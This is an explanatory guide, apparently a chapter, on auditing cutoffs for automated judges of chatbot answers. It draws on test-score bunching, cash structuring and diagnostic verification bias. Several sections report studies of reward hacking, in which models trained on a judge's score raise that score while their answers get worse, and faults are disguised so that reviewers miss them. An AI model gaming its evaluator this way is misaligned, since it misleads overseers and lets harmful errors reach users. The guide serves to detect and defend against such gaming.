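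Dee, Dobbie and colleagues studied 1.6 million exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010 (*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, 2019). They estimate that teachers inflated about 44% of the scores that would have fallen just short of a cutoff, or nearly 6% of all exams. Students were five times as likely to get 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history (Stanford Graduate School of Education, *Stanford study reveals why teachers inflated test scores on New York exam*).

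Rereading only the exams below the cutoff raises scores even if every teacher is honest. Suppose a second reading is equally likely to add two points or take two away. Half the exams at 63 then rise to 65, but none at 66 drop to 64, because nobody rereads those. But honest rescoring can't be the whole explanation, because inflation was somewhat more common in English and social studies, where the state didn't require a second reading.

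In 2011 the state ordered schools to stop rescoring exams with scores just below the cutoffs, and score inflation fell by about 80%. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the grading.

Dee and colleagues found that school ratings and teacher bonuses didn't explain the inflated scores, and argued that teachers mostly wanted to help their students. An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points but lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for an advanced diploma by 9.8 points, apparently because some students moved on without learning the basics. A person reviewing chatbot answers who thinks the rubric is too strict could likewise pass borderline answers with good intentions.

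### How to test for bunching

Bunching is a pile-up of cases on one side of a cutoff that nothing else explains. Dee and colleagues measured it in five steps:

1. Count the exams at each score.
2. Use the grading rules to decide which scores teachers could have changed. For the pass mark of 65, the range started at 60. It ended at the highest score a failing student could reach with one more point on a written answer.
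3. Fit a smooth curve to the counts outside that range.
4. Extend the curve through the range. Count how many exams are missing below the cutoff and how many extra ones there are at or above it. The two numbers should be about equal, because each inflated exam leaves one group and joins the other.
5. Average the two numbers, then divide by the number of exams the curve predicts in the range.

Suppose the chatbot company buys some of its answers from outside writers, and a judge scores them on a fine scale. The curve predicts 44 answers just below the lower cutoff, where they pass automatically, and 40 just above it. The company counts 70 and 16. That is 26 more than predicted below the cutoff and 24 fewer above it, so writers probably moved about 25 answers, or 30% of the 84 predicted.

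Scores can pile up near a cutoff even when no one is gaming it. On certain Regents exams, two different point totals converted to the same final score, which doubled the count at that score, and Dee and colleagues had to correct for this. Automated judges that use only a few confidence values, like Burleigh's Gemini model, can produce much larger pile-ups. A team should therefore compare the counts with those from before anyone knew the cutoff. Even a clear result shows only what share of cases were moved, not which ones.

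### Deposits just under $10,000

US banks have to report cash deposits of more than $10,000. Some customers avoid the report by splitting their cash into smaller deposits, a crime called structuring. *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)*, from the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, gives the example of deposits of $9,900 on several days. In a case described in FinCEN's *Judge Rules Defendant Guilty of Structuring*, all but two of the transactions were between $9,000 and $9,900, and none reached $10,000.

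Banks also have to report suspected structuring, so a customer who splits up deposits to avoid one report can trigger another. The FFIEC, a council of US banking regulators, lists structuring among the suspected crimes that banks report most often, but it warns that two deposits of $9,900 a few days apart may be innocent.

Structuring is easy to find because the customers stay close to the limit. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash*, a conference paper from 2024, notes that banks' screening software detects it easily but is worse at detecting criminal cash mixed into a real business's takings. Bunching tests have the same weakness. They catch people who stop just past a cutoff, but not those whose cases look ordinary in every respect.

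### Training a model on the judge's score

Developers often use an automated judge's score as the reward when they train a language model. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

Training raises the judge's total score, which reflects both the quality of the answers and the judge's bias. If a model can increase the bias part more easily than the quality part, the score goes up without the answers getting better.

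Three studies compared the score used in training with a separate check. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained small models on their own verdicts about school math problems and checked the answers against a key. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained models to give medical advice that met a checklist, then scored the advice on physician-written criteria that weren't used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also used medical checklists, and had a stronger judge from another company grade the answers throughout training.

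| Study | Score of the kind used in training | Separate check |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Rose from 72% to 94% | Stayed at about 20% correct |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Rose from 26.6 to 32.1 | Fell from 54.1 to 26.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Kept rising, to 72% | Peaked at 31.2%, then averaged 28.2% in the last third of training |

None of these separate checks used human ratings; for example, a language model applied the physicians' criteria. The closest evidence from people is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), in which software maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by AI. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated score, after adjusting for how often they rejected good human work. But the automated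 grader ran software tests, and METR didn't study training.

Human ratings can also improve along with the judge's score. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), people preferred the trained model's answer in 50.7% of comparisons and the original model's in 8.7%. A majority of the four automated judges preferred the trained model's answer more often, in 63.3%. The human raters weren't experts and the test was small.

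A flawed judge doesn't always lead to worse answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a judge that scores every answer too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring ones does no harm. According to *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026), the result of choosing by score depends on how good the highest-scoring answers are, rather than on how well the judge agrees with people on average. A developer should therefore have people rate the answers that the judge scores highest.

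### Why faulty answers leave the gray zone

If training rewards a low probability of a fault, an answer scored 0.10 earns less than one scored 0.002. Training therefore pushes answers out of the gray zone, either by removing their faults or by making the faults harder for the judge to detect, so the gray zone can shrink even if the answers haven't improved.

In Zhou's experiment, about 80 of every 100 answers were wrong both before and after training. The judge accepted 51 wrong answers before training and 72 after, so the number it rejected fell from 28 to 8.

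Zhou recorded verdicts rather than confidence, and limited the models' reasoning to keep their accuracy low. When the models could reason fully, they were right far more often, and the gap between the pass rate and true accuracy was 9 to 13 points instead of 74. The danger is greatest when a model makes many errors that training can make look correct.

Suppose the chatbot company trains its chatbot on its judge's score. The company reviews the 500 daily answers scored 0.10, as in the section on reviewers' workload. After training, the only change is that the 50 faulty answers in this group score 0.002, though they still have their faults.

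| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers sent to reviewers | 500 | 450 |
| Faulty answers among them | 50 | 0 |
| Share that reviewers reject | 12.5% | 5% |
| False passes among the 50 | 10 | 50 |
| False passes in total | 50 | 90 |
| Faulty share of answers scored 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Each day, the company saves 50 reviews, but 40 more harmful errors reach users, and these cost as much as 4,000 reviews. The review queue still looks healthier because it has fewer answers and fewer rejections. A manager who saw that reviewers no longer found any faults might reasonably stop the reviews.

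A bunching test wouldn't detect the 50 answers, because they are far below the cutoff, among 8,000 others. The company could find them only by checking answers that had passed automatically.

### When a gray zone discourages gaming

Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, model what happens when people know that a classifier will leave some cases undecided. Each applicant has a true score between −2 and 2, with every value equally likely, and deserves approval if it is above 0. The classifier leaves scores in a gray zone from −T to T undecided. Applicants know this range before they act, and they can make their score look higher but can't improve their true score.

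An applicant gains 1 from approval and nothing from an undecided case. An applicant who fakes a score d higher than their true one loses γd², so nobody will fake by more than K = 1/√γ. The organization loses 1 for each wrong decision and c for each undecided case.

Suppose K is 1. Without a gray zone, every applicant between −1 and 0 fakes a score of 0 and is approved. With T = 1, an applicant has to reach 1 to be approved, and no unqualified applicant can fake a score that high. The organization leaves those between −1 and 0 undecided. If c is 0.3, its average loss per applicant falls from 0.25 to 0.075.

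The next table uses the organization's best gray zone when c is 0.3. The last row shows a range because no gray zone is better than another when faking is that easy.

| Furthest an applicant will fake (K) | Unqualified applicants approved, without and with a gray zone | Average faking per unqualified applicant, without and with a gray zone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 0% | 0.25, 0 |
| 3 | 100%, 50% | 1.0, 1.25 |
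| 5 | 100%, 100% | 1.0, 1.0 to 3.0 |

When faking takes a lot of effort, the gray zone deters it. When faking takes fairly little effort, fewer unqualified applicants succeed, but the ones who succeed have to fake more. When it takes very little effort, everyone gets through and the gray zone can only add to the faking. A model in training is probably closest to the last case, because changing how its answers look takes almost no effort.

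If the cost of a review, c, is above 0.5, the best gray zone is only half as wide, and some unqualified applicants get through even when K is 1.

Alkarmi and colleagues prove that the best gray zone never leaves the organization worse off, because the organization can always choose not to have one, but it can hurt qualified applicants. With K and T both at 1, half of the qualified applicants have true scores between 0 and 1, and this half also exaggerates to escape the gray zone. On average, they lose a third of what approval is worth by exaggerating, and they would have lost nothing without a gray zone.

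Accurate human review reduces this burden. If undecided cases go to the chatbot company's reviewers, a sound case still has a 95% chance of passing, so escaping review is worth only 0.05 and its author would fake by at most √0.05 × K, or 0.22K. Reviewers pass a faulty case 20% of the time, so escaping review is worth 0.80 and its author would fake by up to 0.89K. Review therefore removes most of the pressure on honest people but only a little of the temptation for others. It also gives people whose faulty cases would fail automatically a reason to aim for the gray zone, where they have a one in five chance of passing.

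### Random checks on both sides

If reviewers check a random share of automatic verdicts, a case that gets past the cutoff may still be reviewed. If they check 5% of verdicts and catch 80% of faults, a disguised fault has a 4% chance of being found. By the same arithmetic, this shortens the distance an applicant will fake by only 2%. If getting caught also brings a penalty ten times the value of approval, the distance shrinks by a quarter. Without a penalty, random checks of the size an audit needs detect gaming better than they deter it.

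The checks should cover both automatic passes and automatic failures, and reviewers shouldn't know which kind they are reading. Under the Regents rules, by contrast, every teacher who rescored an exam knew that the student was about to fail. Checking 5% of the 9,200 answers that pass automatically would take 460 reviews a day, nearly doubling the company's review work.

### A judge kept out of training

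A judge's score is bound to rise when developers train on it, so it can't show whether the answers improved. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) makes this argument and reports that its gains held up when two judges from other model families rescored the answers without the training rubric. Yang and colleagues used their separate judge only every 20 training steps because it cost 20 times as much as the training judge.

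A separate judge may miss the same errors. After training, a panel of three judges from different developers still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in Zhou's experiment, even though all three had to agree. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was grading, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 72% to 1%. This method suits math problems, which have one right answer, better than open-ended advice.

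A stronger training judge also limits gaming. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined the medical checklist items that the training judge counted as newly satisfied by a model. With a weak judge, the share of these items that three leading models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training, while with a stronger judge it stayed between 15% and 21%.

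But even with the stronger judge, leading models that didn't see the checklist preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of prompts. About 90% of the checklist's weight rewarded answers for including something, and little of it penalized errors or padding. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this imbalance encouraged long answers with more false claims. A better judge can't correct a checklist that leaves out what matters, so people need to read some of the trained model's answers without using the checklist.

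The separate judge also loses its independence if developers keep choosing the version of the model that it scores highest. Their choices then favor versions that benefit from the judge's mistakes, so the developers need a new check.

### Secret and changing cutoffs

Only graders had the charts that converted points on a Regents exam into a final score. This kept students from aiming for exactly 65, the cutoff, but it couldn't stop the teachers who graded the exams. Keeping a cutoff secret doesn't stop a model in training from gaming it either, because the model learns from its rewards which answers score well, even if it is never given the cutoff.

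Varying the standard makes it harder to learn. Yang and colleagues removed a random 30% to 50% of the checklist items at each training step. On science questions, the score from a separate judge still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when the checklist stayed the same.

A varying cutoff treats identical work differently. If the chatbot company sent a random half of the answers scored 0.02 to reviewers, the reviewers would wrongly reject about 29 sound answers a day, while equally good ones passed unread. That may not matter much for a company's own chatbot, but a student, or a user whose post disappeared, would have good reason to object.

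Keeping the cutoff secret protects the organization from gaming, but it also makes decisions hard to challenge. People who don't know the cutoff can't tell whether the organization applied it correctly, and outsiders can't test for bunching around it.

The Texas rule, which sends people the tenth of responses scored with the least confidence, is a reasonable compromise between openness and secrecy. The rule is public, but a student can't aim for the boundary because it depends on everyone else's responses. An organization can similarly publish its rule, its error rates and the way to appeal, and give the exact cutoffs only to independent auditors. Full secrecy is easier to justify for fraud detection, where knowing the cutoff mostly helps criminals, than for exams or benefits.

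### Controlling who can move a cutoff

None of these defenses stops the organization itself from gaming the threshold. It can narrow the gray zone to save on reviews when users bear most of the harm, or report a low error rate without reporting what share of cases the judge decided without a human. It can also fool itself by tuning the judge on too few cases. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a code-quality judge on ten cases, and it ended up matching those ten rather than human judgment in general.

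Requiring logged approval makes changes to the cutoffs visible. Each entry should give the old and new cutoffs, the reason for the change, the approver and the estimated effect on last month's cases. The approver should be someone who isn't responsible for the review budget. A log can't prevent a bad decision that everyone supports, but it lets an auditor see whether cutoffs tend to change just before a report is due.

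Waiting for approval delays the response to a new kind of fault, so the company can let staff widen the gray zone immediately and require approval only to narrow it. A manager who asked to automatically pass the answers scored 0.10 would have to state in the request that this saves 500 reviews a day and lets through 40 more harmful errors.

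## Auditing and resetting the threshold after launch

After launch, the chatbot company gets human verdicts on the 500 answers a day that it escalates. Another 9,200 pass automatically without human review. Each day, 50 of the 224 faulty answers reach users, but the company's records make it look as if none do, because they include only the faults that the judge or a reviewer caught.

### Verification bias

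Medical researchers have the same problem when doctors order a definitive test mainly for patients with a suspicious first result. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this partial verification bias and explains that it makes the first test's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

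*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an invented example in which 500 people have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 have cancer. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

But only one in ten people with a normal scan had a biopsy, so those 5 cancers represent about 50. Scaling up both groups gives about 67 cancers among people with abnormal scans and 50 among people with normal ones. Sensitivity falls to 57%, and specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

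*Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* credits this correction to Begg and Greenes. It works only if the people who had a biopsy are typical of everyone with the same scan result and similar symptoms. This makes user complaints about a chatbot a poor substitute for an audit, since people complain about the errors they notice. Auditing a random sample of answers avoids this problem.

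The correction is also unreliable when it is based on only a few missed cases. If the biopsies had found 3 cancers among people with normal scans instead of 5, the corrected sensitivity would be 69%, and if they had found 8, it would be 45%.

### Weighting the audited answers

Suppose that each day the company audits 300 of the answers scored 0.002 and 100 of those scored 0.02. Each audited answer represents a number of answers equal to the total with that score divided by the number audited. The table shows the expected results over ten days if the auditors find every fault.

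| Score | Passed | Audited | Faults found | Each audited answer stands for | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 80,000 | 3,000 | 6 | 26.7 | 160 |
| 0.02 | 12,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 12 | 240 |

The total is 400 faults in ten days, or 40 a day. Without the weights, the company would apply the overall rate of 26 in 4,000 to all 92,000 answers and estimate 60 a day. To get all false passes, it adds the 10 or so that reviewers miss to the 40. A separate sample of about 30 automatic failures a day is enough to estimate false fails, because more than half of those answers are sound.

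A judge's ratings can sometimes reduce the number of human reviews that an estimate needs. Kim gives a formula for this. If the estimate would take n* human reviews without the judge, and the judge has rated N cases, the number of human reviews needed is

N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²),

where R² is the squared correlation between the judge's ratings and human ones. With an R² of 0.7 and 2,000 judge ratings, 65 human reviews give as precise an estimate as 200 would on their own.

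The chatbot company can't expect such a saving in its audit. R² is about 0.35 across all 10,000 answers but less than 0.01 among the 9,200 that pass, because the company has already used the score to remove most of the faulty answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises using the human ratings alone when R² is below 0.2.

### How long it takes to notice a change

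In the gaming example, training the chatbot on the judge's score moved 50 faulty answers a day from a score of 0.10 to 0.002. The daily audit of 300 answers scored 0.002 would then find about 2.5 faults on average instead of 0.6. One day's audit is too short to detect the change reliably, because three or more faults turn up on 2% of normal days and on only 45% of days after the change. Over ten days, the audit would find about 25 faults on average instead of 6. An alarm set at 13 faults over ten days would catch the change more than 99% of the time and go off by chance less than 1% of the time.

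The company can react sooner by using CUSUM, a method that tracks a running number. The number starts at 1. Each day, the company multiplies it by 0.156, then by 4.1 for every fault found, and resets it to 1 if it has fallen below 1. The 4.1 is the ratio of the two fault rates, and 0.156 is e raised to minus the difference between the expected daily counts. A day with no faults or one fault lowers the number, while a day with three multiplies it by about 11. With an alarm at 1,000, false alarms occur less than once in 1,000 days on average, and the company detects the change after about five days.

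An ordinary significance test is much less reliable when it is repeated, because each repetition is another chance for a false alarm. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, ran one after every new observation and got a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for a test designed for continuous checking.

Auditing 150 answers scored 0.002 each day instead of 300 would save 150 reviews a day but delay the alarm by four or five days. Each day of delay is as bad as 4,000 extra reviews, so the larger sample is worthwhile if the changes the alarm detects happen more than about three times a year.

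If the company audited 300 answers that scored 0.02, near the cutoff, and only 100 that scored 0.002, it would take about two weeks to notice the gaming, because all the disguised faults score 0.002. It would find more than twice as many faults, though, because more of the answers near the cutoff are faulty.

Auditors might miss half the faults that the judge also missed, in which case the alarm would take nine or ten days to go off. They might also flag sound answers by mistake. As with calibration labels, these false reports could outnumber the real faults, so a specialist should confirm each reported fault before the company counts it.

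### One mammography AI on three machines

A cutoff that works in one place can fail in another, even with the same model. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening program that used machines from three makers. The AI scored each exam from 0 to 100. They used the Youden index to find the best single cutoff for all the exams, which was 23, and the best cutoff for each machine.

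| Machine | Median score | Flagged at 23 | Own cutoff | Flagged at own cutoff | Cancers flagged at 23 | Cancers flagged at own cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 23.5% | 37 | 12.9% | 67 of 74 | 65 of 74 |
| GE | 8 | 22.7% | 30 | 17.2% | 19 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| Philips | 3 | 5.0% | 16 | 8.4% | 23 of 35 | 27 of 35 |
| All | 7 | 18.6% | | 12.7% | 109 of 130 | 111 of 130 |

Using a separate cutoff for each machine cut the number of flagged exams by almost a third. On the Siemens machine, the higher cutoff removed about 1,250 flags but missed two more cancers. On the Philips machine, the lower cutoff added about 200 flags and found four more cancers. The benefit may be smaller on new exams, because Blum and colleagues chose and tested the cutoffs on the same set of exams.

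Even with a separate cutoff for the Philips machine, the AI flagged only 27 of the 35 cancers imaged on it, while double reading had found 33. The AI's maker had trained it mostly on images from other manufacturers' machines. A separate cutoff can correct for scores that are uniformly too low, but it can't help if the AI is worse at recognizing cancer in those images. Blum and colleagues say a program may have to stop using the AI on such a machine. They also warn that radiologists who don't know about the difference could be wrongly reassured by a low score.

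### New judges, prompts and workloads

Replacing a judge with a newer version can have the same effect as changing the mammography machine. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. From the old version to the new, between 37% and 59% of the top 30% list changed. Running the same version twice also changes the list, but switching versions added 12, 35 and 14 percentage points to that noise for the three models.

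One new version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different explanation for each. On code reviews, it could still tell good work from bad.

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new version with about 200 calls on anchors, a fixed set of cases whose quality is already known.

| Result on the anchors | What to do |
|---|---|
| More than half get the same score, or good and bad cases score nearly alike | Don't use the new version |
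| The ranking changes more than it does when the same version runs twice | Rescore the cases or keep the old version |
| The ranking holds, but more than 10% of cases cross the cutoff | Recalibrate |

Testing with anchors can identify the kind of problem better than its size. In a comparison of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the newer model was stricter, and 12.5% of the anchors crossed the cutoff, compared with 33% of a larger set of proposals. Recalibrating on the anchors reduced the larger set's figure to 19%, so the company should label more cases before it sets a new cutoff.

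A provider can also change a model without telling its customers. Li's method detects this by having the current judge regularly rescore human-labeled anchors. The anchors stay the same, so if their scores shift, the judge must have changed. Switching from one Gemini model to another raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on one data set and 50 of 60 on another, typically after 100 to 110 rescored anchors. With 50 anchors, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the switch in only 7% of runs. Judge calls are cheap enough for the chatbot company to rescore 200 anchors every day.

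Anchors can't reveal a change in the work the judge receives. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had one judge grade biology answers from two small models. The judge's Youden index was 0.53 on Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.18 on Gemma 3's. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's verdicts put it 11.5 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 21.8 points. So if the chatbot company releases a new version, it needs fresh labels on that version's answers.

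### Reviewers who get better or worse

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The English readers in the section on reviewers' workload changed in the opposite direction, calling back fewer women as a session went on. A company can't assume either pattern, so it has to measure its own reviewers.

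Mou and colleagues trained a system to decide when to defer to a person using the time and the person's recent record. With simulated experts based on three real image annotators, it was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a system that ignored time. Most of the benefit came from learning how an expert's accuracy usually changes during a session. Withholding all feedback on the expert's recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, but feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern.

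This feedback is also incomplete, because it measures a person's accuracy only on the cases the system sends them. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers can't detect when the person's accuracy recovers. The chatbot company automatically fails answers scored 0.30, because that costs 7.00 per answer and review costs 7.35. If its reviewers' miss rate fell from 20% to 15%, review would cost 5.85 per answer, and switching to it would save 230 a day. To detect that improvement, the company would have to include faulty answers scored 0.30 among the known faults it hides in the review queue.

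### Recalibrating with fresh human grades

The verdicts reviewers already produce each day seem useful for recalibration. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small language model that grades short exam answers. Teachers grade the answers on which the model has low confidence, and the system uses their grades to retrain the model and recalibrate its confidence. The experiments used existing grades in place of live teachers.

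On a data mining exam, the model graded 98% of answers on its own before the first round of corrections and 35% of a new batch afterward. Its agreement with teachers on those answers rose from 0.72 to 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, probably in part because it graded fewer of them. On elementary science questions, agreement was 0.76, 0.41 and 0.72 after three successive rounds, so a team should test each retrained model before using it.

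The best correction to the model's confidence also differed across the three data sets. It made confidence more extreme on the data mining exam and less extreme on the other two, so a correction borrowed from another course could easily make calibration worse.

After each round, Raikote and colleagues recalibrate on the answers that the model settled alone. They could do this because their data sets had a grade for every answer. In a real class, nobody would have graded the answers the model settled, and recalibrating only on the escalated ones would bring back verification bias. The missing grades therefore have to come from an audit sample.

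Frequent recalibration can also fit a judge too closely to the cases it currently sees. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, repeatedly rewrote a judge's prompt to match human ratings of chatbot conversations, then abruptly changed the mix of conversations. All twelve setups immediately lost some of their advantage over the original prompt, and in some runs the rewritten prompts did worse than the original. Most setups recovered only part of that loss.

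Kleinkop and colleagues found that rewriting the prompt when recent errors passed a limit worked better than rewriting it on a fixed schedule in six of eight comparisons. The best setting used the latest 20 human ratings and waited for 20 new ones after each rewrite. But they had an immediate human rating for every case. Twenty answers from the chatbot company's audit would usually contain no faults, so the company should wait for a set number of confirmed faults instead.

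### Resetting a cutoff

For each answer, the company should log:

- the score, the verdict and the cutoffs in force;
- the versions of the judge, the prompt and the chatbot;
- the reviewer's first verdict and the final one;
- the probability that the answer would enter the audit, which the company needs for weighting.

Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could use records of reviewers' accuracy to monitor individual workers, so the company should restrict who can see the records.

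| Signal | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor scores shift | A changed judge or prompt | Restore the old version or recalibrate |
| Audits find more faults, but anchor scores are stable | New kinds of work, or gaming | Read the faults and label fresh answers |
| Reviewers miss more of the known faults | Fatigue, new staff or rarer faults | Reduce the workload and measure again |
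| The escalated share changes, but audits and anchors are stable | A different mix of easy and hard work | Adjust staffing |

The company should also recalibrate before any planned change to the judge, prompt or chatbot, without waiting for a signal.

Sometimes a cutoff should stay where it is after an alarm. After the gaming, 0.8% of answers with a score of 0.002 are faulty, still well below the 1.9% at which review becomes worthwhile. Sending all 8,050 of them to reviewers would cost about 6,800 more a day than passing them. The company should instead go back to the previous chatbot and improve the judge before training on its score again.

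If a cutoff does need to change, the company can reset it in five steps:

1. Confirm the faults and use the anchors to check whether the judge has changed.
2. Undo the change that caused the problem, if possible. Staff can widen the gray zone in the meantime.
3. Label a new random sample of current answers across all scores, and repeat the calibration.
4. Apply the old and new cutoffs to the same logged answers and compare their total daily costs, including reviewers' mistakes. Narrowing the gray zone still needs independent approval.
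5. Restart the running number with the new normal fault rate.

The company should move a cutoff only when the evidence for doing so exceeds the margin of error. Even 1,000 audited answers every ten days are too few to tell whether answers scored 0.02 are worth reviewing. If the company moved the cutoff to match the latest count each time, it would start or stop 1,200 daily reviews at nearly half of its ten-day checks, even though nothing had changed.
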